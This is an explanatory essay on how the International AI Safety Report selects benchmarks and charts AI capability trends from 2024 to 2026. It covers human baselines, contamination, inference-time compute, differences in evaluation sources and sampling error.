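# How the International AI Safety Report Selects Benchmarks and Charts AI Capability Trends

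## The report and its capability charts, 2024 to 2026

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring synthesis of research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. Its Chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Mila, the Quebec AI institute. The series originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support an internationally shared scientific account of advanced AI. The editions from 2024 to 2026 each have a section on capabilities, where a few charts show how fast AI has been improving.

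### Mandate, authors and reviewers

The report's mandate is to summarise existing research and leave policy to governments. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, writes that policymakers must choose how to balance the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also make no specific policy recommendations. Because the report is a summary, its writers ran no tests for it. Each performance chart draws on results from a research institute, a university group or sometimes the company that built the model. Whoever ran the test also decided how to prompt the model and how much computing power to allow it.

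The 2026 edition has a writing team of more than 30 people, who work under the Chair and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and have full discretion over the content. Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Panel gives only technical feedback and endorses no particular policy. Mila and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, provide the secretariat. The Chair has ultimate responsibility for the report, although, according to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent his views or those of any individual contributor.

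Outside specialists review early drafts of the report. A consolidated draft then goes to the Panel, to a group of senior advisers that includes Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and to representatives of industry and civil society. The writers consider the comments and adopt those they think appropriate. Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among the industry reviewers, all of which build systems of the kind that the charts rank. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, supplies the data for the 2026 edition's main benchmark chart, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI belongs to that edition's writing group. Both overlaps are relevant to any claim that the charts are wholly independent of the field, though neither is evidence that a chart is skewed.

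Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, promises to cite only high-quality work but accepts some that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait. The indicators of quality include a clear description of methods and their limitations, a fair discussion of objections, and influence in the scientific community. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, put an asterisk on any reference that an AI company published, and on any preprint for which at least half of the authors work at for-profit AI companies. In that edition, the source of the first chart, the data company Scale AI, has an asterisk, but the source of the second, Epoch AI, does not.

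### The editions

The interim report appeared in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, and its organisers presented it at the AI Seoul Summit. Seventy-five experts contributed to it. The first full report followed in January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It had 96 expert contributors and used evidence published before 5 December 2024.

The First Key Update, published in October 2025, is a short publication on capabilities and their implications for risk. It exists because a yearly report cannot keep pace with the field. A Second Key Update, published in November 2025, covers technical safeguards. The second full report is dated February 2026. More than 100 experts guided it, and it uses evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out subjects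 the 2025 report covered, such as copyright and environmental impact. Because the report now defines its risks by frontier capabilities, measuring capabilities matters more than it did before.

The two dates for evidence are *data cut-offs*, dates after which no new results enter a chart. A chart can therefore be weeks old when it is published and many months old when someone quotes it.

### Terms for reading the charts

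A chart of AI capability shows how systems behave on tests. In the interim report, Bengio points out that nobody observes a capability directly, so researchers infer it from what a system does in many contexts. The inference can change after the model is finished, because users often discover better ways to prompt it, such as asking it to think step by step.

Researchers usually compare AI systems using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, is a set of real-world software engineering problems, and a system's score is the share it solves.

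A *headline score* is the percentage of one benchmark's tasks that the best system solves. In an October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best model as of August 2025 scored about 26% on Humanity's Last Exam, or roughly 650 correct answers on a collection of more than 2,500 expert-written questions. A headline score may not carry over to other systems or tasks. According to the same update, top models solved over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, while the best AI agents (systems that use tools and act with little human oversight) completed 30% of 175 workplace tasks in a simulation of a small software firm.

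Many charts compare an AI model's score with a *human baseline*, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The choice of group affects when models appear to match humans. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly above random guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 70% in September 2024, which Bengio equates with the performance of people who hold a PhD in the field of each question. People without such expertise cannot answer the questions correctly even with internet access, so models would probably have matched a non-expert baseline earlier. For MATH, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, the January 2025 report compares models with an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, a demanding standard that seems to rest on one person's score.

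*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out. The interim report mentions cases in which developers accidentally trained models on benchmark solutions. The October 2025 update cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified that found up to 35% verbatim overlap between models' text and the benchmark problems, against 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues read the overlap as a sign of memorisation. The overlap does not show how many percentage points of the score are due to memory, and there is usually no way to find out because, according to the 2026 report, most developers do not currently track or disclose contamination.

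*Inference-time compute* is the computing power that a model uses while it produces an answer, as opposed to during training. A model uses more of it when it writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", or when it generates several answers and a selection method picks one. OpenAI's o1, which writes such chains, scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for the earlier GPT-4o. Some of this gap comes from differences in training, so it is better evidence that more inference-time compute raises scores than of how much it raises them.

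On the size there is other evidence. Bengio cites two studies in which performance rose approximately with the logarithm of inference-time compute. With *C* for the compute per question, and *a* and *b* for constants that depend on the model and the benchmark, the relation is

score ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀(*C*).

Every tenfold increase in compute then adds about *b* percentage points. Going from 10 units to 100 raises the score as much as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step takes ten times as much additional compute. The relation can hold only over a limited range, since no score exceeds 100%. Within that range, the same model can get many different scores depending on its compute budget, so a score reported without that budget is incomplete. A score is also incomplete without a description of the *scaffold*, the software around a model (tools, prompts, retries) that it uses to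 attempt a task.

### The charts in each edition

The interim report has the chart with the longest time span, Figure 2, which shows benchmark results from 1998 to 2024 in fields from handwriting and speech recognition to mathematics. A solid black line marks human-level performance. Two other charts plot performance against scale. One plots loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting the next word (lower is better), against training compute. The other plots results on Big-Bench, a broad collection of language tasks, against model size.

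In January 2025 Bengio kept the long comparison with human performance, using data from Kiela and colleagues and from the papers that introduced the newer benchmarks. He warned in the caption that some of the early results came from models that were not general-purpose. He also kept the chart of loss against compute from Hoffmann and colleagues. Three charts were new. One shows the rise in scores on GPQA Diamond, with data from Epoch AI. Another shows how many words a dollar buys from models that reach the same score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Bengio calls this chart primarily illustrative in the caption, because reported prices and scores depend on the method of evaluation. The third comes from Wijk and colleagues, who gave AI agents and expert human engineers the same open-ended research engineering tasks. The agents did better when both had two hours or less, but the humans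 did better with eight hours or more.

The same edition has another chart, Figure 0.1, outside its capability chapter. After the writing period closed on 5 December 2024, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3. Bengio responded by adding a Chair's note at the front of the report and the chart, where a shaded region marks o3's gain over the previous best results. He wrote that, on one test of abstract reasoning, o3 had achieved a breakthrough that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach.

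The note calls for some caution as evidence because the o3 scores were early results from the developer, and Bengio himself added that there was no public information about the model's real-world capabilities. The chart also places o3 at its announcement date and every other model at its release date. Because a model can be announced well before its release, this makes the final rise look somewhat steeper than it would if all the models were dated the same way. The caption notes this difference and also that some of the newer models benefited from better scaffolding and more computation at test time.

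The First Key Update has two capability charts, each for a single benchmark. The February 2026 report has three. In one, Bengio and colleagues plot four benchmarks using data from Epoch AI. Another, taken from Muennighoff and colleagues, shows the effect of inference-time compute in tests of a model called s1. The third, from Kwa and colleagues, tracks the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with 80% success.

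The table below lists these charts. It leaves out diagrams, surveys of AI use, and charts of inputs or money, such as training compute (Figure 1 in the interim report, Figure 1.7 in 2025, Figure 1.6 in 2026) and company revenue. Where a caption has no dates, the period comes from the accompanying text.

| Edition | Figure | What it plots | Period | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2024 | 2 | Scores on benchmarks including MNIST, ImageNet, GLUE, MMLU, MATH and GPQA, against human level | 1998 to 2024 | Published compilation and benchmark papers |
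| Bengio, May 2024 | 3 | Loss against training compute | No time axis | Scaling study |
| Bengio, May 2024 | 4 | Big-Bench performance against model size | No time axis | Big-Bench paper |
| Bengio, January 2025 | 0.1 (Chair's note) | Scores on tests including FrontierMath, ARC-AGI, AIME 2024 and SWE-bench, with o3's gain shaded | June 2023 to December 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Epoch AI and benchmark authors |
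| Bengio, January 2025 | 1.3 | Scores on GPQA Diamond | June 2023 to September 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Bengio, January 2025 | 1.4 | AI against human performance on selected benchmarks | 1998 to 2024 | Kiela and colleagues; benchmark papers |
| Bengio, January 2025 | 1.5 | Words per dollar at a fixed MMLU score | 2022 to 2024 | Developers' papers and price lists |
| Bengio, January 2025 | 1.6 | Loss against training compute | No time axis | Hoffmann and colleagues |
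| Bengio, January 2025 | 1.9 | AI agents against human engineers, by time allowed | Agents released in 2024 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 | 1 | Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2024 to August 2025 | Scale AI |
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 | 2 | Share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Epoch AI |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | 1.4 | Scores on SWE-bench Verified, MATH, FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond | April 2023 to November 2025 | Epoch AI |
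| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | 1.5 | Accuracy on AIME 24 and GPQA Diamond against inference-time compute | No time axis | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | 1.7 | Length of software tasks that agents complete with 80% success | 2019 to 2025 | Kwa and colleagues |

The main benchmark chart in the first edition, from 2024, covered 26 years and showed machines catching up with people. The chart in the latest edition, from 2026, covers 31 months and shows recent systems overtaking one another on hard tests. Bengio and colleagues refer to this chart when they write that AI systems now perform at or above the level of human experts on standardised evaluations, but its caption gives no human baseline, so readers need to find human scores elsewhere to check the claim.

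The benchmarks have also changed. Of the nine that the interim report's caption mentions, only MATH and GPQA (in its Diamond version) remain in the 2026 chart. Humanity's Last Exam, which opened the October 2025 update, is absent from that chart four months later. GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and SWE-bench appear in the charts of both full reports, so the two editions are easiest to compare on these three, provided that the test sets and testing conditions stayed the same.

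## Choosing the benchmarks

The 2026 chart shows four benchmarks together, but the same percentage means something different on each because the tasks differ in length, in how evaluators mark them and in the score a system can get by guessing. The table covers these four, plus Humanity's Last Exam and AIME, which appear in other charts of the series.

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | What the system submits | Score from guessing | Human baseline in the report series |
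|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | One of four letters | 25% | Experts with a PhD in the field, about 70% |
| MATH | 5,000 for testing, 1,324 of them at the hardest level | A number or formula | Near 0% | One Olympiad gold medallist |
| FrontierMath | Several hundred, in four tiers | An answer that a program can check | Near 0% | None |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | A change to a program's code | Near 0% | None |
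| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | A short answer or a choice among options | A few per cent | None |
| AIME | 15 per paper | A whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | Qualifying mark for the next contest |

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a subset of the GPQA benchmark. According to Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, it contains questions that expert validators answered correctly but few other people did. Because the questions were chosen partly because the validators got them right, the validators' own score would overstate what experts can do, so a fair baseline needs other experts. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, a documentation page for its version of the test, gives an expert baseline of 69.7%.

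The page also has a sample question about which of four energy differences would allow someone to distinguish two quantum states clearly: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts (eV). A physicist would use the uncertainty principle, which implies that a state lasting for a time τ has a range of energies about ħ/τ wide, where ħ is 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV·s. If the shorter-lived state lasts a nanosecond (10⁻⁹ s), its range is about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV wide. The difference between the states has to exceed this width, and only 10⁻⁴ eV does.

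A test-taker can also correctly choose 10⁻⁴ eV without knowing the lifetimes or the principle. A larger difference is always easier to detect, so if exactly one option is correct, it must be the largest. We can't tell from one sample question how many of the 198 have such a shortcut, but the multiple-choice format creates the risk.

The score is the share of correct letters. Epoch AI gives no credit when a model's answer lacks the required form, so a model with bad formatting can score below the guessing level. For a well-formatted model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, the expected score *s* is

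*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75.

Corrected for guessing, GPT-4's score of 33% in June 2023 corresponds to knowing about 11% of the answers. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), an article that accompanied the October 2025 update, reports a score of 85% for leading models, which corresponds to about 80%. A chart of raw scores therefore gives GPQA Diamond a higher floor than the other three benchmarks and understates its rise.

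With so few questions, chance can also affect the score. The standard error of a score *s* is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions. In a December 2025 run, the UK AI Security Institute measured 71.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 65% to 78% and includes the expert baseline, so this run is not enough to tell whether the model is better than the experts.

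### MATH, AIME and FrontierMath

MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions. According to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, it has 12,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Level 5 accounts for 1,324 of the test problems, or 26%. A grader compares only the system's final answer with the answer key, so a correct method earns no credit if an arithmetic slip makes the answer wrong.

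The caption of the 2026 chart says only "MATH". However, the data come from Epoch AI, which has a separate Level 5 benchmark, so the line probably covers only the hardest level. The caption does not confirm this, and the difference can be large. Take an imaginary model that solves 95% of the problems at Levels 1 to 4 and 60% at Level 5. Its score on the whole test set is

0.735 × 95% + 0.265 × 60% ≈ 86%,

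which is 26 points above its Level 5 score. In January 2025 Bengio reported that o1 scored 94.8% on MATH and matched an Olympiad gold medallist. Anyone who looks for this result in the 2026 chart may be comparing two different tests, and the medallist's score is not a baseline for Level 5 alone.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong secondary-school students. Each exam has only 15 questions, so one question is worth 6.7 percentage points. Bengio notes that OpenAI's o1 scored high enough to qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The qualifying mark is a useful reference point, though it is not the average score of a defined group of people. The MATH benchmark includes some AIME problems, so improvements on the two benchmarks are not fully independent evidence.

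FrontierMath is much harder. Epoch AI describes it as several hundred unpublished problems by mathematicians. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Because the problems are unpublished, models are less likely to have seen them in training. When the benchmark came out, Epoch AI found that models solved less than 2% of the problems. Bengio and colleagues report that the best score rose from about 10% at the start of 2025 to about 25% by October. They add that the problems take experts hours or days. This indicates difficulty, but it isn't a human baseline, which would measure how many of the problems a given expert solves.

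The 2026 caption does not specify which tiers its FrontierMath line includes. Bengio and colleagues also quote expert forecasts for FrontierMath, but these cover only undergraduate-level problems. If the line includes harder tiers, it is unsuitable for checking those forecasts.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from the histories of open-source software projects written in Python. Each problem includes a description of a bug or missing feature and the project's code from before the maintainers dealt with it. The AI system has to change the code to fix the bug or add the feature.

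Suppose users of a calendar library complain of an error whenever they add one month to 31 January. The system gets the complaint and the code, finds the function that adds months, and changes it to return the last day of February. Evaluators then run tests that the system has not seen. Some of these failed before the maintainers' own fix and should now pass, such as a test that 31 January 2023 plus one month gives 28 February 2023. Others passed before and must still pass, such as a test that 15 March plus one month gives 15 April. If every test passes, the problem counts as solved and adds 0.2 percentage points to the score. Otherwise it adds nothing.

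The tests in this example are also stricter than the description, which can happen in real problems too. The complaint leaves open whether the right result is 28 February or 3 March. A system that chooses 3 March fails, although some users would be happy with that result. This kind of mismatch lowers the highest attainable score.

No edition gives a human score for this benchmark. Developers fixed every problem in it, so the human score is in one sense 100%, but they usually knew the project well and had no fixed time limit. That score is therefore not a baseline for someone seeing the code for the first time.

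Results also depend on the scaffold, and the series appears to contain an example. In January 2025 Bengio wrote that the top system's success rate on a "high-quality subset" of SWE-bench rose from 22% to 45% between April and August 2024. In the October 2025 update, Bengio put the best models at almost 0% at the beginning of 2024 and 40% late that year. If the subset is SWE-bench Verified, as seems likely, these figures conflict, because the best score to date on a fixed set of tasks cannot fall. The two editions probably used different collections of results, perhaps with different scaffolds.

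### Humanity's Last Exam

Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a catalogue from a company that compares AI models, describes Humanity's Last Exam as a closed-ended test (each question has a definite answer) across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Most questions call for a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple-choice.

*Technical Performance*, a chapter in a survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), describes the benchmark as "built to be hard for AI and favorable to human experts". Scores on a test built to be hard for current models start near zero by design, so some of the later rise in the curve reflects the choice of starting point. The description also leaves open which human experts to compare with. The "human baseline" could be one specialist or a panel of them, and a panel would do far better than any one of its members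 because nobody is a specialist in all of the more than 100 fields the test covers.

### Results that the 2026 edition cites without charting

Bengio and colleagues support their claim of expert-level performance with two results that are not in the chart. One is a score of over 90% on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects from chemistry to law. Guessing yields 25%, and the benchmark's creators estimated expert accuracy at about 90%. The current score comes from a 2024 OpenAI page, and the January 2025 edition already included models above 92%, so the claim adds no newer evidence on MMLU. An MMLU line would have been nearly flat at the top for the second half of the chart's period, which is a good reason to leave it out.

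The MMLU score and the GPQA figure of over 80% next to it come from companies that build models, while the chart uses Epoch AI's data. Quoting the sentence and the chart together therefore mixes two kinds of source.

The other result comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) of July 2025, where models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level by solving five of the six problems under competition-like conditions. This 83% does not belong on a chart of benchmark scores, because the IMO sets new problems every year, their difficulty varies, and human graders mark written proofs. A drop from five problems solved to four the next year could reflect a harder paper. The new problems are also the main strength of the result, because a model can't have memorised the solutions in training.

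The editions differ in how they describe the systems that achieved this. In October 2025, Bengio called them general-purpose AI models. Four months later, Bengio and colleagues described them as reasoning systems "specialised for mathematical problem-solving", and named Google's Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased experimental model from OpenAI. The difference is important for a report on general-purpose AI because a specialised system's results are evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but weaker evidence of what the same system can do elsewhere.

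### Inferring the selection criteria

The captions and surrounding text in the 2025 and 2026 editions contain no rule for choosing benchmarks. Bengio described the tests in the Chair's note of January 2025 as some of the field's most challenging. Bengio and colleagues call the four benchmarks in the 2026 chart "key" and say they cover challenging problems. They give further details on benchmark performance in a technical supplement. The choices suggest four criteria: coverage of science, coding and mathematics; difficulty; room for improvement; and a series of results over time.

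The benchmarks cover three fields unevenly, with two for mathematics and one each for science and coding. In the October 2025 update, Bengio argues that better mathematical reasoning also helps with other work, such as verifying safety-critical software, solving scientific problems and doing AI research. This is the nearest thing in the series to an explicit reason for choosing a type of test. It would justify including mathematics, but not necessarily making it half the chart's benchmarks.

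GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified all meet the criterion of difficulty. MATH meets it only if the chart uses Level 5, because the full benchmark includes problems at primary-school level. The criterion may have come from Epoch AI along with the data. When Epoch AI launched its benchmarking hub, it said that it aimed to track "the hardest and most informative benchmarks", and GPQA Diamond was one of the first two on the hub.

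Room for improvement doesn't explain the selection well, because it varied widely across the benchmarks. FrontierMath had plenty in late 2025, and SWE-bench Verified had some. GPQA Diamond had little, with leading models at 85% and the experts at about 70%. MATH had almost none, if o1's 94.8% is any guide. The caption suggests that Bengio and colleagues included MATH to illustrate the improvement of reasoning systems such as o1 on mathematical tasks. A benchmark that models have nearly exhausted can still illustrate a past jump, even though it has too little room left to measure another.

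The remaining criterion, an available time series, fits all four benchmarks. A time series requires someone to have run enough models under similar conditions. It can start before the benchmark existed, because evaluators can run old models on a new test. Epoch AI had results for all four benchmarks, which explains the selection about as well as any property of the tests. Results from one source are also easier to put on one chart.

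### Why Humanity's Last Exam disappeared

Humanity's Last Exam is a good test of these inferred criteria because it meets most of them but was still left out of the 2026 chart. It covers more fields than any of the four benchmarks. It was difficult, and the best score in August 2025 was 26%, which left a lot of room for improvement. It also had a time series going back to models from early 2024.

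No edition explains the omission. Saturation is an unlikely reason, given the 26%, and doubts about the answer key probably aren't sufficient either. The first reference in the October 2025 update is an analysis that found many likely errors in the chemistry and biology questions, so the writers knew of the problem when they put the benchmark in their opening chart.

The different purposes of the two publications explain more. The update covered changes since January 2025, so a new test with quickly rising scores suited it. Its chart had room for a sample question, which gives non-specialists some idea of what "expert-level" means. The 2026 chart starts in April 2023, about a year before the series for Humanity's Last Exam begins, and has to fit several benchmarks.

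The data source may also have contributed to the omission. The update relied on data from Scale AI, while the 2026 chart used data from Epoch AI alone. This explanation is not conclusive, because Epoch AI's hub also includes data from external projects. The change of source and the longer period together seem the most likely reasons. The omission makes it harder for readers of both publications to find out whether the rapid rise of 2025 continued.

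### What the selection leaves out

The 2026 chart also has no abstract puzzles, although the chart in the January 2025 Chair's note included a set called ARC-AGI. In these puzzles, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025, but the 2026 chart omits it too. Puzzles of this type require little specialist knowledge, so they can expose weaknesses that science and mathematics exams miss. Bengio and colleagues do note one such weakness in their text, which is that models often perform poorly at simple spatial tasks such as counting the objects in a scene.

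The chart also has no test of computer use, in which an agent works with websites and ordinary software. Results on such tests were much lower in 2025. In one evaluation that Bengio cites, the best model succeeded on 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip or making a purchase. In another, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks in a customer service simulation, which specialists judged realistic in 90% of cases. Bengio and colleagues add that a pop-up advertisement can derail an agent.

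The chart also omits languages other than English. Bengio and colleagues cite an evaluation across 83 languages in which models did substantially worse on languages with non-Latin scripts and on those with little digital text. In a study of cultural knowledge, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. A government that relies on the chart to judge what AI can do for its citizens may therefore overestimate it. The size of the error depends on the language and can't be read from the chart.

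Finally, the chart omits tests of paid and remote work. Bengio and colleagues mention in one sentence that recent benchmarks have begun to measure such tasks, and cite GDPval, the AI Productivity Index, the Remote Labor Index and UpBench without giving their results. Leaving these four off the chart is understandable, both because their references all carry the asterisk for industry affiliation and because they came out between September and November 2025, just before the data cut-off, so hardly any results over time existed. But these tests come closest to measuring how much of people's work AI can do, which is what many readers want to learn from the chart.

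Most of these omissions make the chart look more favourable to AI, because scores on the missing tests were lower. It is unclear whether they also make progress look faster, since a system can start from a low level and still improve quickly. Bengio cites preliminary data on visual computer use in which the rate of improvement was similar to that in software tasks, although the level was lower and the evidence less robust.

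### A short list of checkable tests

There is a good case for a short list of well-known tests. The January 2025 and 2026 editions both describe the evidence on AI capabilities as a patchwork, and policymakers have limited time to sort through it. Repeating a few tests from one edition to the next lets them see change. Well-known tests also attract scrutiny, so outsiders are more likely to find wrong answers or rerun the models. If the writers keep to a fixed list, they have less freedom to pick whichever test best supports a point.

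Such tests are useful partly because they have definite answers. Epoch AI's *AI in math* makes the case for mathematics on the grounds that a computer can check the answers and that the most difficult problems are ones no human has yet solved or could solve only with new research. Two evaluators who check the same answer will give it the same mark. They might disagree about an essay or a business plan, and an AI judge would add its own errors.

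The objection is that developers also benefit from checkable answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model is trained by attempting problems and receiving a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct. This training and automatically scored benchmarks both need a fast, reliable check, so tasks that are easy to score are also the easiest to train on in this way. Bengio and colleagues make this connection when they describe the progress of 2025 as striking "in domains where answers can be easily verified", and give Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond as examples. All four benchmarks in the 2026 chart have easily verified answers.

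How much this matters depends on whether skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other work. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree, and that most evidence on reasoning techniques is still limited to mathematics, programming and similar fields. They also cite a study in which an AI agent wrote functional code that needed significant human effort before a real project could use it, because of problems with documentation, formatting and quality. An automatic test of whether the code works would have missed those problems. The study covers only software, so it can't settle the question for other fields.

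The objection seems strong enough to change the list, but not to abandon short lists. A chart with four lines could keep GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified for continuity and replace MATH with a test of remote work or computer use. MATH is the easiest to drop because FrontierMath would still cover mathematics and the jump that MATH shows is already on record. The new line would be short at first and would depend more on human judges. Unlike any of the present four, it would start at a low score on work that somebody has paid for.

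## Drawing the trend from benchmark scores

Turning a set of benchmarks into a trend requires choosing which systems to plot, whose results to use and how to join the points. The main example is Figure 1.4 of the 2026 report, the chart of four benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues caption it as the "scores of leading general-purpose AI systems", but they do not define "leading" or give margins of error or maximum scores.

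### Which systems count as leading

"Leading" could mean at least two things. The chart could show a *frontier line*, which joins the best score reached up to each date, or it could follow the prominent models of each period, whether or not they set a record. Suppose five models score 50%, 46%, 58%, 55% and 64%, in order of release. The frontier line runs 50, 50, 58, 58, 64 and can never fall. A line through all five models falls twice, and a reader might mistake a company's release of a cheaper model for a setback in the field. The frontier line avoids that mistake, but it doesn't show how far behind the other models are.

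The captions in the October 2025 update are a little more informative. For Figure 2, on SWE-bench Verified, Bengio writes that the share of problems the best systems can solve rose from 41% to over 60% in less than a year, which describes the frontier. The title of Figure 1, on Humanity's Last Exam, refers to "various" systems and its caption to "leading" ones, so some of its points may represent models that were not the best at the time. In a chart like this, only the points that set a new record show how fast the frontier is advancing.

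The starting date also affects the rate. In the update, Bengio compares a score of about 26% on Humanity's Last Exam in August 2025 with less than 5% for models released in early 2024. In the article that accompanied it, Bengio and colleagues compare about 25% with about 5% at the beginning of 2025. Both comparisons can be correct if the best score hardly moved during 2024. But the first gives a rise of roughly 1.2 percentage points a month over 18 months, and the second about 2.2 points a month over nine. The rate nearly doubles because the second comparison leaves out the flat period. A stepped frontier line would show that period, but a straight line from the first point to the last would not.

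### Where the points come from

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) took its data for MMLU, Big-Bench and GPQA from the papers that introduced those benchmarks, according to its chart caption. Those papers include scores only for models that existed when the benchmark came out, so scores for later models have to come from another source. The 2026 chart uses Epoch AI's AI Benchmarking Hub, a database that combines Epoch AI's own test runs with results from external projects. The 2026 chart's caption does not identify which points come from Epoch AI's runs and which from external projects, or what scaffold the evaluators used.

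FrontierMath is the clearest case of the four. Bengio and colleagues report scores of about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and about 20% for its smaller o4-mini, and attribute them to Epoch AI's own evaluations. According to Our World in Data, which publishes charts on global trends, models submit each answer as Python code, can use Python while they work, and get one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. The scores therefore measure mathematical ability with access to Python. Because one organisation runs the tests, the points on this line are probably more comparable than points from several sources would be.

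Compiling scores for other benchmarks requires a more mixed set of sources. For SWE-Bench Pro, another software engineering test, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a leaderboard by Scale AI, a company announcement labelled "self-reported" and another company's announcement of a record that an outside party had audited. These sources meet different standards of evidence, but their scores look the same when plotted on a chart.

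The report marks industry-affiliated references with an asterisk. This helps only partly, because the asterisk does not identify who ran a particular test. In the 2026 text, the MMLU and GPQA scores have an asterisk but Epoch AI's hub does not, so a developer's own score can reach the chart through an unmarked database.

The asterisk also does not reflect funding. According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI developed FrontierMath with money from OpenAI, whose models it tests. The funding does not show that any score is wrong, but outsiders would find the scores hard to check because only 12 of the problems are public. A score of 25% on 12 problems would have a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, far too large to confirm or refute Epoch AI's figure.

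### A test case: SWE-bench Verified in 2025

In October 2025, Bengio reported that the top models scored over 60% on SWE-bench Verified, based on Epoch AI's data. Developers were claiming higher scores. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), whose current version covers models up to March 2026, lists GPT-5 at 74.9%, the score OpenAI announced in August 2025.

The best score in Epoch AI's data was probably in the 60s. A score of 74.9% is also "over 60%", so the two figures don't strictly conflict, but someone whose chart reached 75% would hardly describe it that way. If the best score was 62%, the gap is about 13 percentage points, or 64 of the 500 tasks. That is more than four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is a poor explanation.

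There are several better ones:

- **Date.** The chart ends in mid-2025 and may not include GPT-5. In that case part of the gap is real progress between one model and the next.
- **Scaffold.** A developer can fit the tools and prompts to its own model, whereas an evaluator who compares many companies' models has a reason to give them all the same ones. A scaffold that lets the model run a project's existing tests before it submits a fix, for example, will catch some errors that a simpler one misses.
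- **Inference-time compute.** For another OpenAI entry, the survey uses an independent result from Vals AI and adds in a note that OpenAI itself reports 80.0% "with Thinking mode enabled". A different setting can therefore produce a different score for what a table lists as one model.
- **Excluded tasks.** Suppose 25 of the 500 tasks fail to run on a developer's computers, and its model solves 356 of the other 475. The developer can report 75%, but the score is 71% if the 25 missing tasks count as failures.

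We cannot tell from the published figures how much of the gap each cause explains. Excluded tasks are unlikely to explain more than a few points, but the scaffold and the compute budget could each explain much more.

The gap has a large effect on the trend. Epoch AI's series rises by about 20 points, from 41% to just over 60%. Replacing only the last point with OpenAI's 74.9% makes the rise about 34 points. Some of the additional 14 points may come from the change of evaluator, but all of them would appear on the chart as AI progress.

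Developers' scores may be too high because developers have an incentive to choose flattering settings, but independent scores may be too low if the evaluator uses a scaffold that does not suit the model. Such underestimates matter in a safety report, because a model may be more capable when someone sets it up well. A trend line needs constant conditions, so it should use one evaluator's results throughout. The highest credible developer score could appear beside the line as a separate, labelled marker to show what a better setup may achieve.

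### Sampling error

Chance affects scores even when one evaluator tests every model the same way. The formula from the previous section gives a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks. About 95% of the time, the score is within two standard errors of the model's true success rate on tasks of that kind.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
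|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 85% | 2.5 points | 80% to 90% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 25% | 2.5 points | 20% to 30% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60% | 2.2 points | 56% to 64% |
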